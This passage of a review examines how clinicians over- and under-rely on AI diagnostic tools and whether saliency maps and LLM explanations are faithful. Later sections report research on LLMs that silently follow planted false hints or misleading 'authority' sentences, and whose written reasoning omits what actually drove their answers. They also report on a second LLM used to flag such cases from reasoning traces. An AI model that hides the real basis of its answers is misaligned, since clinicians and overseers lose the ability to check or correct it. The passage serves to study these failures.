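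An AI suggestion can also lead a clinician to stop considering other diagnoses too early. Suppose an LLM lists pulmonary embolism as a patient's most likely diagnosis. The doctor checks whether the patient is breathless and has a fast pulse, finds both, and orders a scan. Pneumonia can cause the same signs, but she may not consider it once she has a diagnosis that fits. Because her findings are accurate, she feels that she has verified the suggestion.

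Properly checking an LLM's diagnosis would take a doctor longer than a radiologist needs to look at a marked spot. Sánchez hypothesizes that it takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently. If he is right, doctors will be most tempted to skip the check when the AI has saved them the most effort.

Clinicians sometimes change their minds without looking at the evidence again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for revising a reading after they saw the AI's output. When they changed the category, they said they had overlooked a finding about as often as they said they trusted the AI more than their own judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more. Changing the category can improve a reading, but a change in confidence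 alone may only make a resident surer of the same reading.

Errors of omission are different because the clinician has no suggestion to question. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They apparently treated an unmarked image as a sign that nothing was there. The study was small and contained an unusually high number of AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Requiring doctors to check every AI suggestion would not help them find cancers the AI left unmarked.

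Time pressure makes relying on the AI more attractive. In one study in the review by Jackson and colleagues, a time limit lowered clinicians' diagnostic performance when they worked alone. With AI support, clinicians under the same limit did as well as those without a time limit, because they relied on the AI. This helps patients when the AI is right, but a hurried clinician is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

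Long shifts may add to the problem. The registration of a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists fatigue as a pressure that weakens analytical thinking. It also lists diffusion of responsibility, in which a doctor feels less answerable for a decision because software contributed to it, and cognitive offloading, in which she leaves the thinking to the software. These factors could plausibly make automation bias worse on a busy ward than in an experiment, but vignette studies with rested volunteers do not measure them.

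### Who is more vulnerable?

Inexperienced clinicians seem more likely to be misled by a wrong output, at least with images. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in the same 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

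A study of medical students helps explain why weaker clinicians are both the most likely to benefit from AI and the easiest to mislead. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The students had already attended a lecture on the limits of AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26, and those with the lowest initial scores gained most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse reported being more influenced by the AI than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They apparently recognised that the AI had changed their minds without knowing whether it had made their answers better.

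Evidence conflicts on whether expertise protects physicians from wrong LLM outputs. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that laypeople's diagnostic accuracy fell by about 21% when an LLM gave a wrong answer with a fluent explanation, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Physicians with more clinical experience were more resistant. But in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, qualified physicians with special training still did much worse when given flawed advice. The physicians in the learning experiments had worked for more than ten years on average and made the same mistakes as the public.

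Jackson and colleagues found ten studies of how expertise affects what clinicians do with AI advice. In five, experts followed the AI less often than non-experts, and the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice specifically, and another found that more self-confident clinicians were less susceptible to it.

Experience may protect a clinician when she can use it to check the output, which would explain most of these results. A radiologist who has seen thousands of brain scans can recognise a harmless variation that the AI has mistaken for an aneurysm. Her experience can't help her with an imaginary disease and an imaginary drug, and it may not help much with a difficult case outside her specialty. If this explanation is right, years in practice are a poor guide to who can safely supervise an AI, and a hospital would need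 to know how well a clinician performs the particular task unaided.

Experts may also follow less wrong advice because they follow less advice overall. Tschandl and colleagues recommended that experts who are confident in their first diagnosis ignore AI support or do without it. In the autism study by Leroy and colleagues, fully trained clinicians were right in four of the six decisions where the software was wrong, while trainees were right in none of four. When the software was right, trainees made the correct decision in 11 of 16 cases and fully trained clinicians in only 9 of 16. The numbers are tiny, but they fit a general distrust of the software better than an ability to spot its errors.

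## What is lost when clinicians reject a correct output?

Suppose a radiologist dismisses a correct AI mark on a mammogram and tells the patient that her scan is normal. She goes home, as she would have from a clinic without AI. If the cancer is found two years later, the clinic will probably record it as one the radiologist missed. Nobody will know that the AI had marked it unless someone checks the old output.

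Such errors are even harder to find because a rejected output may not lead to a follow-up test. A radiologist who accepts a false mark may order a biopsy, which then shows the mark was wrong. If she rejects a true mark, she orders nothing, so no test reveals her mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that whether patients get further tests depends on the radiologist's own assessment, which economists call the selective labels problem. Following a false all-clear is just as hard to detect, so over-reliance isn't always visible either. Better records would help, but participants in the Geneva workshops run by Bjelogrlic and colleagues rejected a proposal to note the AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan.

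Most of what we know about under-reliance therefore comes from experiments, where researchers have decided in advance which answers count as right.

### Radiologists who discount the AI

In a study first published in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that estimates the probability of each of several findings. Radiologists saw some X-rays alone and others with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

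CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its estimates with the radiologists' own would have raised the AUC to 0.88. But radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities were no more accurate on average than those who did not. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced radiologists' average error by 4%.

The radiologists had not ignored the AI, since its probabilities brought their estimates about 18% closer to its own. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without AI, and fitted this model:

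log-odds of final estimate = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds of own estimate

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its output should multiply the odds. For someone who combined the two sources perfectly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. The radiologists' *d* was 0.88, but their *b* was only 0.26. If a radiologist thinks a finding is as likely as not, and the AI's output should multiply the odds by nine, she should then put the probability at 90%. With these weights, she would put it at about 64%.

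If this were the only mistake, the AI would still have made the radiologists more accurate, though by less than it could have. Agarwal and colleagues prove that seeing an AI's output never makes people do worse if their only mistake is giving it too little weight. But these radiologists did worse with the AI when it was uncertain, and their gains when it was confident that a finding was absent cancelled out those losses.

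The losses came from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist puts the chance at 50% because of a faint shadow. The AI, which has analysed the same shadow, gives 30%. That should probably make her less sure. But if she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she will become more sure, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. With the weights from the experiment, she moves up to 59%. If she gave the AI full weight while making the same mistake, she would reach 79%, so telling her to trust the AI more would make this error worse.

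The radiologists had received more preparation than many clinicians get. They learned how the researchers had developed CheXpert, that it used only the X-ray, how it performed on different findings and how it compared with radiologists. They also saw 50 example cases and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Even so, the radiologists combined its estimates with their own badly.

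### Physicians with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a larger gap between how well an AI did alone and how well doctors did with it. In November and December 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

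Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%. Sánchez notes that the interval rules out a large benefit from access to GPT-4 but not a modest one.

The physicians may never have seen the answers that scored 92%, so the study does not show that they rejected excellent advice. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds and entered the full case with all the questions, while the physicians typed whatever they liked. A physician who asks a narrow question and gets a poor reply has not rejected a correct output. The scoring gave points for writing out evidence for and against each diagnosis, which may also have favoured GPT-4 because the physicians had only about nine minutes per case. GPT-4's score comes from just three runs through the six cases.

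According to Sánchez, the proposed explanations include poor prompting, attachment to a first diagnosis and dismissal of correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of them. Goh and colleagues saved the physicians' conversations with GPT-4. Researchers could measure under-reliance directly by counting how often GPT-4 offered the right diagnosis in these conversations and the physician left it out.

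The same model did help physicians with a different task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial that ended in April 2024 at the same three institutions, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing patients in five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Perhaps doctors find it easier to add a suggestion to a treatment plan than to give up a diagnosis, but the trial did not test this.

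GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might change these results in either direction. The trial by Qazi and colleagues used the newer ChatGPT-4o, but it had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show how much physicians gained from the advice. Some physicians in the trial never looked at sound recommendations, which is a simpler kind of under-reliance.

### Is rejecting good advice the more common failure?

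Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) argue in *Calibrating Reliance* that clinicians who get a second opinion from AI reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. They pooled six simulated studies with just over 300 clinicians, who read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy images. All six used the three-step design described earlier. The AI was right about 80% of the time in the five studies for which the paper gives its accuracy.

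When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians kept their own answer 72% of the time. The share ranged from 56% for seven orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays to 87% for 12 radiologists reading knee scans. These figures include cases where clinicians were right to keep their answer, so they don't measure under-reliance by themselves.

The pooled odds are more informative. Clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right changed their answer about a third of the time (their relative AI reliance). Clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept theirs about 80% of the time (their relative self-reliance). The spinal X-ray study was the only one in which clinicians accepted more corrections than they rejected. It also had the largest gain in accuracy, about nine percentage points, even though the AI was less accurate than the average participant.

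The study's headline result is weaker evidence. Cabitza and colleagues report that "appropriate reliance" was only 28%, but their measure leaves out some cases that clinicians handled well. When the clinician and the AI were both right, the case counts only if the clinician became more confident afterwards, so a clinician who was already completely confident could not score. When both were wrong and the clinician kept her answer, the case counts only if she became less confident.

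In the invented table of 1,000 cases, clinicians accepted 55 corrections and resisted wrong advice 40 times. If their confidence never changed in the other cases, their appropriate reliance would be 9.5%. With the same decisions, it would be 94.5% if their confidence always rose when both they and the AI were right and always fell when both were wrong. Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe the result as "well below chance", but guessing would not produce 50% on this measure.

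Having to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion may also have caused some of the under-reliance, as Schemmer and colleagues suspected of their hotel-review experiment. Doctors who see the suggestion at the outset may behave differently, as the radiologists misled by wrong mammogram categories did. The study is therefore good evidence that clinicians under-use advice that arrives after their own diagnosis, but it doesn't establish that under-reliance is the bigger problem across medicine.

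### Why clinicians reject correct outputs

Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which clinicians who distrusted AI before using it agreed with it less often. Showing clinicians a system's test results might help, since another study in their review found that doing so increased trust. But Agarwal's radiologists had seen such results and still gave the AI too little weight, so greater trust does not guarantee better decisions.

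An output is harder to use when it contradicts the clinician's own view and she cannot see the reason for it. Jackson and colleagues cite evidence from real deployments that clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgment, and that patients' outcomes did not change as a result. The rejections are understandable. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has pneumonia, and an AI gives a 70% probability of pulmonary embolism. She may keep her diagnosis because she knows her reasons for it, whereas she can't tell from the number whether the AI picked up something she overlooked or made a mistake.

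Better understanding is most likely to help here. If the system could show her that a laboratory value from last night had raised the probability, she could check the value and reconsider. But the explanation would have to be faithful, and she would need time to look at it. Knowing which information the AI had used would also help her avoid counting the same evidence twice. Telling her once may not be enough, since Agarwal's radiologists knew that the AI relied on the same X-ray but still treated its estimate as independent.

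Fear of liability could also lead doctors to reject correct advice. A doctor who follows usual practice can say that her colleagues would have done the same. If she departs from usual practice because of advice from software she cannot inspect, and the patient is harmed, she may struggle to justify the decision. Fear of being blamed for ignoring the AI could instead lead her to follow its advice.

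Agarwal and colleagues tested one version of this idea, in which liability makes radiologists willing to raise their estimate of disease after seeing the AI but unwilling to lower it. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. However, the cases were old and nobody could sue over the answers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how doctors behave when a patient's care is at stake. An explanation might help a doctor defend her decision, but lawmakers, insurers and hospitals would have to settle who is responsible if the decision is wrong.

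Earlier false alarms give clinicians a more reasonable motive to ignore AI. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition, and an alert catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It will go off for 16 patients who have the condition and 98 who do not. A doctor who assumes that every alert is false will be right about six times out of seven, which will reinforce the habit, but she will dismiss all 16 correct warnings.

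Understanding can solve part of this problem. If the doctor knows that one alert in seven is correct, and that the developers expected this, she may see each alert as a reason for a quick check rather than as a diagnosis that is usually wrong. But she still has to make 98 unnecessary checks, and she may not have time for them on a busy ward. A more accurate alert would help her more than a better explanation of this one. Sepsis alerts have the same problem.

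### Should clinicians defer more?

These experiments seem to suggest that clinicians should follow AI more often. For yes-or-no questions, there is a simple way to check. When a clinician and an AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the clinician's accuracy without help, both on the same patients. Then:

share of cases where only the AI is right − share where only the clinician is right = *a* − *h*

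This holds however much their errors overlap, because the cases where both are right count equally toward each one's accuracy. If the clinician can go only by average accuracy, she should defer in disagreements when the AI is more accurate than she is, and keep her answer when it is less accurate. In the invented table, the AI was right in 100 of the 150 disagreements. If the AI's accuracy fell to 80% at another hospital while the clinicians' stayed at 85%, always deferring would lose five correct answers in every 100 patients, so overrides that looked like under-reliance at the first hospital would on balance protect patients at the second.

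Lasko and colleagues warned that an AI's accuracy in an experiment may not carry over to a clinician's own patients. The X-rays in Agarwal's experiment all came from Stanford, where an earlier study had found that a previous version of CheXpert matched or surpassed the hospital's radiologists on five findings. Even on these X-rays, about a fifth of the radiologists in the experiment were more accurate than the AI, so always following it would have made them less accurate.

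Written cases also leave out much of a clinician's work. In the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, clinicians had already selected and summarised the information, and Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not justify using an LLM without a physician. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a system on ordinary patient records and classified 178 failures in 148 patients. In 42 patients, the system recommended action before gathering the information it needed, sometimes because it relied on old entries without checking that they were current. For one patient, it correctly recognised a dangerous interaction between methotrexate and an anti-inflammatory drug, and recommended withholding the methotrexate. It missed that withholding the drug could make a serious condition return, and that it would have been better to ask a specialist. A doctor who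 overrode this advice would have corrected an error while rejecting an output that was partly correct.

Newer models have not removed the problem for unusual patients. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real cases chosen because they were unusual. All seven failed the same 11 cases, often in the same way. On one hip X-ray, for example, every system missed the same second fracture. These cases don't measure average accuracy, but they show that a doctor who checks one AI against another may get the same mistake from both.

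Average accuracy is also too crude a guide when the output shows how confident the AI is. In Agarwal's experiment, the AI did better than radiologists when it was confident that a finding was absent, and radiologists did better when the AI was uncertain. The researchers calculated how a hospital should divide the work if missed findings were very harmful. Radiologists would handle about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's estimate, and the AI would decide the rest alone. This plan is for radiologists who combine the evidence as badly as those in the experiment did. If they could learn to combine it properly, the best plan would be for them to use the AI's estimate in many more cases.

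Besides deferring to the AI or overruling it, a clinician who disagrees with it can ask another human for an opinion, a third approach that Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma describe in the ethical debate. In the invented example, this would mean 150 extra opinions for every 1,000 patients. The second clinician would have a chance to save 100 correct outputs that the first might have rejected, and 50 correct diagnoses that the first might have given up in deference to the AI.

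## Do explanations show how the system reached its output?

A clinician who disagrees with an AI output could weigh it better if she knew why the system gave it. Most systems can show her an apparent reason, which may not be the real one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes how plausible an explanation is to people from how faithful it is to the model. Reading an explanation lets a doctor judge only its plausibility, because the explanation could highlight the fracture on an X-ray even if the model reacted to a label in the corner. Researchers have to test for faithfulness, usually by changing the model or the patient's data and checking whether the explanation changes when it should.

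### How software produces explanations

A saliency map often starts from gradients. A neural network turns the pixels of an X-ray into a score for, say, fracture. The gradient at a pixel is the rate at which that score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter:

saliency of a pixel = ∂(score) / ∂(brightness of the pixel)

The software calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, which is called the gradient, and colours the pixels with the largest gradients. If the score were 3 × pixel A + 0.5 × pixel B, the gradients would be 3 and 0.5, and the map would highlight A. A real network is more complex, so its gradients describe only the effect of small changes to the image at hand. Dimming a shadow slightly may hardly affect the score even if removing the shadow would change the diagnosis.

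Several variants are meant to improve on plain gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Grad-CAM uses a coarse grid of features from the network's last convolutional layer, so it tends to produce smooth blobs. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backward through the network and tends to produce crisp outlines.

Some systems show similar past cases instead. A dermatologist might see a photograph of a mole next to three photographs of other moles with confirmed diagnoses. In some designs, the network produces its output by measuring how similar the new image is to stored examples, or prototypes, so the comparison is part of the calculation. In others, separate software looks up similar cases after the network has produced its output. Either way, the clinician sees which images the system treats as similar but not why,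 and the system may have matched them on lighting rather than on the shape of the mole.

Some models, such as the additive pneumonia model or a short set of if-then rules, are simple enough to read directly and need no separate explanation. But doctors can read them only if they understand the inputs, and nobody could make sense of a list of points assigned to each of a million pixels. Whether hospitals should insist on readable models where they exist is a separate dispute.

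An LLM writes its reasons as it writes any other text, by predicting one piece at a time. Many recent models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. The model uses these steps as input when it writes the answer, so they can influence it, unlike reasons written afterwards. Clinicians may not see the steps. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that users often get only a summary by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing".

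### Dividing a risk score between two findings

For predictions from a patient's record, feature attribution lists how much each input moved the output. A popular method uses Shapley values, a game theory technique for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for a patient with neither raised lactate nor advanced age. It predicts 18% with raised lactate alone, 14% with advanced age alone and 30% with both. The patient has both, so the list has to divide a rise of 20 percentage points between two findings. The amount each one adds depends on which the software puts in first:

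| Order | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 18 − 10 = 8 | 30 − 18 = 12 |
| Age first | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 12 | 8 |

The Shapley values are the averages, 12 points for lactate and 8 for age, and they add up to the full 20.

These numbers are exact but easy to misread. A doctor who sees "lactate: +12" may think the model would have predicted 18% if the lactate had been normal. It would have predicted 14%, a fall of 16 points, because the two findings together raise the predicted risk by 8 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley method gives each finding half of that extra rise.

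Real models have many more inputs. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the values. The values also depend on how the software handles a missing input. The example treats "no raised lactate" as a normal result, but the software could instead fill in the average for all patients, which would change the list.

As with the asthma rule, even a perfect list describes the model and does not show that the model is medically right. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) makes the similar point that attribution tools show which inputs most influenced a prediction, but not what association the model had learned.

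### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether common saliency maps depend on the network at all. They took a network that classified everyday photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, producing the maps again after each step. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that described its learning should have changed completely.

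The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same no matter how many layers they randomised. With integrated gradients, the signed values lost their correlation with the original map almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several layers, so someone who judged the map by eye could have missed that the network was broken.

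In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels before training. A network can memorise shuffled labels, but it can only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit when applied to a network trained this way on handwritten digits. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that such maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A map that sharply outlines a tumour may therefore reflect only the edges in the image, rather than anything the network learned.

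Later work made the verdict on individual methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the images. When its researchers used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. (In a photograph of a single bird, a good map and a tracing of the outlines may look much the same.)

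Other tests hide the highlighted pixels and check whether the output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes a flaw in these too. Researchers often cover the pixels with a fixed colour, and the output may change because the network never saw such patches in training rather than because the hidden pixels mattered. So failing a test does not always mean that a method is bad. Passing the randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

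### Location and shortcuts

Radiologists would naturally check a saliency map by seeing whether it marks the disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared maps from seven saliency methods with outlines drawn by radiologists. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best, but all seven methods did worse than a radiologist, and the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologist was largest for small or irregular findings.

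Such a comparison cannot show whether a map is faithful to the network. If the network bases its diagnosis on something outside the lungs, a faithful map should miss the disease. A map that marks the disease would be more reassuring, but it would show less accurately how the network reached its diagnosis.

Networks sometimes learn to use a feature that predicts the right answer in their training data but has nothing to do with the disease. This is called shortcut learning. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. The X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 had mostly come from different sources, so a network could do well by recognising where an image came from. Saliency maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark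 the left or right side of the body. The networks were much less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals.

Explanations helped here, but under favourable conditions. The researchers were looking for a fault, had many maps to compare, and could test their suspicion on outside data. A clinician with one patient might dismiss a bright spot on a letter as noise, or see one on the lung and never learn that the network had also used the letter. The case is good evidence that developers should inspect explanations before they release a system, but much weaker evidence that a map will reveal a shortcut on the ward.

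### Newer image models

Hospitals can now also consider vision-language models, which are LLMs that can answer questions about images, such as "Is the heart enlarged?" Developers often explain the answers with a heatmap of the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes at a given step.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) checked whether these heatmaps mark the areas that drive the model's answer. They divided each chest X-ray into a grid of up to 256 squares, greyed out one square at a time, and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then correlated the resulting map with the heatmap. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

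For several versions of Google's MedGemma, the scores ranged from −0.17 to −0.05, so the highlighted squares were if anything slightly less important than the others. Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, scored −0.12. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, scored +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its heatmap had almost nothing to explain. On a second set of X-rays, the MedGemma scores were about +0.06, so the sign of these correlations means little. All of them were close to zero.

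The researchers also ran the location tests on two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers to show that a good map could pass. Both did better than chance, which is a low standard. The brightest point on one classifier's map fell inside the radiologists' outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with 25% for shuffled outlines. One type of MedGemma heatmap did at least as well on that measure. The study gives good reason to distrust attention heatmaps from these models, but its evidence for trusting the maps from older classifiers is weaker.

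### Do an LLM's reasons match what drives its answer?

An LLM's explanation usually mentions particular facts about the patient, so researchers can check whether those facts matter to the answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, took 30 questions from a set of medical licensing exam questions and removed one detail at a time. They collected 50 answers to each version and measured how far the answers shifted. A faithful model should cite the details that shift its answers and leave out those that don't, so the researchers scored faithfulness as a correlation:

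faithfulness = correlation between a detail's effect on the answers and how often the explanations cite it

GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These scores are imprecise because there were so few questions, and Claude's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59.

One question asked about the long-term treatment of a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. She was alert when she reached hospital, insisted that she was fat and refused fluids and meals. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other detail, with an effect of 0.32, but its explanations never mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were only 0.07 and 0.10, so a doctor who relied on them to check the answer would have looked at the wrong findings.

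These models are old, but newer ones show similar gaps. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered between 86% and 92% correctly. They then added a false hint, such as "The correct answer is option B." The models chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. About half of Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. Following such a hint may be reasonable, because the user might know the answer, but the explanation should still mention it.

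A second test in the same study is harder to interpret. Each step of the model's reasoning had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time, and the answer changed in only about 10% of cases. They think this probably shows that the reasons were rationalisations. But exam questions often give several signs of the same disease, and a good doctor would also keep her diagnosis without one of them. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the method a useful template, but notes the study's small size and its restriction to multiple-choice questions.

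In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited details in medical cases. They changed "reports fever" to "does not report fever", swapped "mild" and "severe", or altered the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of about 10,600 edited cases, 11 open models neither mentioned the new detail in their reasoning nor changed their answer. For example, when they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, one model still discussed the acute form.

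When a model gave the same answer after a question was edited, it was usually not a mistake. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found no clear change in the right answer in 98.5% of them. The models may also have taken some details into account without repeating them. Xu and colleagues therefore ran two more tests. In the first, they deleted or altered parts of the written reasoning and had the models continue from there. Accuracy barely changed for most of the 14 models tested. In the second, they told nine models to answer without reasoning, and the typical model did about as well as it had with reasoning.

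Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it did not determine the answer. They accept that it may still describe the case correctly. Their open models were small, and a model might depend more on its written steps when it needs them to solve a harder problem.

### Errors hidden in the patient's record

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 exam questions. The sentence either gave an invented clinical fact that favoured a wrong answer or asserted that the wrong answer was correct. An LLM that reads patient records could encounter something similar, because a doctor's mistaken diagnosis can be copied from note to note until it looks like established history.

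GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026, gave the suggested wrong answer 21% of the time after an invented fact and 49% of the time after a bare assertion. An assertion from an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the named option by 71 percentage points, while the same assertion from a patient raised it by only 4 points. A senior colleague's mistaken note may therefore be more likely to mislead such a system than a patient's mistaken belief.

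On a subset of 1,153 questions, the researchers checked whether the models mentioned the misleading sentence. The full reasoning traces, which were available for two open models, mentioned it in 81% to 98% of cases. The final responses, which are what a user normally sees, mentioned it in 7% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the type of sentence. When the sentence was a bare assertion, GPT-5.4's responses omitted it 87% of the time, and most of those responses adopted the wrong answer.

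Researchers disagree about whether leaving something out makes an explanation unfaithful. Linzmayer and Elhadad examined 40 reasoning traces from a small model that had been given a misleading sentence with a question and had reached the wrong answer without mentioning that sentence. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the question without the misleading sentence, and let the model finish. The later the cut, the more often the model still reached the wrong answer. The sentence had therefore influenced reasoning that never mentioned it. All 40 traces came from one model, so the result may not hold for others.

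Full reasoning traces at least make errors easier to catch. A second LLM, told what to look for, flagged 78% of the misled answers from one model's traces and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones. From final responses alone, it never flagged more than 32%. The researchers developed the instructions on the same data, so the 78% rate would probably be lower on new data. The leading models' developers withhold the full traces, so hospitals that use those models have only the less informative text.

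A reason can be worth checking even if it did not produce the model's answer. If an LLM suggests pulmonary embolism and cites a swollen leg, the doctor can examine the leg. If it is swollen, she has real evidence for the diagnosis, but she still does not know whether the LLM based its suggestion on the leg or on an error in an old note. The tests therefore do not support Lack and colleagues' argument that people should be discouraged from asking models to give users reasons at all.

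## Do explanations help clinicians separate right outputs from wrong ones?

A good explanation should make clinicians follow right outputs more often and wrong ones less often. This would raise both *p* and *q* in the formula for final accuracy, where *p* is clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right and *q* is their accuracy when the AI is wrong. In most experiments that report the two separately, explanations raised *p* and either lowered *q* or hardly changed it. Average accuracy can rise even when clinicians catch fewer of the AI's errors, because right outputs are more common than wrong ones.

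### A bias that explanations should have revealed

To test explanations, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure and showed them predictions from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased. Explanations should have been useful here, because a biased model repeats the same kind of mistake, and marking the parts of the image it relied on might reveal the bias. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that biased predictions with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and that the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias.

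That figure shows that the explanations were a poor safeguard, but not that they made matters worse, because it includes the harm from the wrong predictions themselves. The doctors in the pneumonia project had an easier task because the asthma rule described all patients in one readable sentence. Jabbour's clinicians had to infer a model's bias from marks on individual images while also trying to make a diagnosis.

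Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. Local explanations concern the image at hand, for example by marking the area that supports a finding, while global explanations concern how the system works in general. When the advice was right, physicians were more accurate with local explanations (92.8%) than with global ones (85.3%). When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was low with both, at 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

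With a *p* of 0.928 and a *q* of 0.236, physicians would be more accurate than the AI only if the AI's accuracy were below about 77%.

### Reasons make all advice more persuasive

*AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues) measured how explanations changed the beliefs of 257 medical students in their clinical years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 cases, each with five possible diagnoses. For each case, the student divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and divided the points again. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw the clinical findings that supported it, such as pain in the lower right abdomen for appendicitis. The AI was right in 73.4% of cases.

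The researchers define accuracy as the probability that a student put on the right diagnosis. According to their abstract, explanations raised it by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. For an AI with accuracy *a*, the net effect in percentage points is:

net effect = 4.3·a − 4.6·(1 − a)

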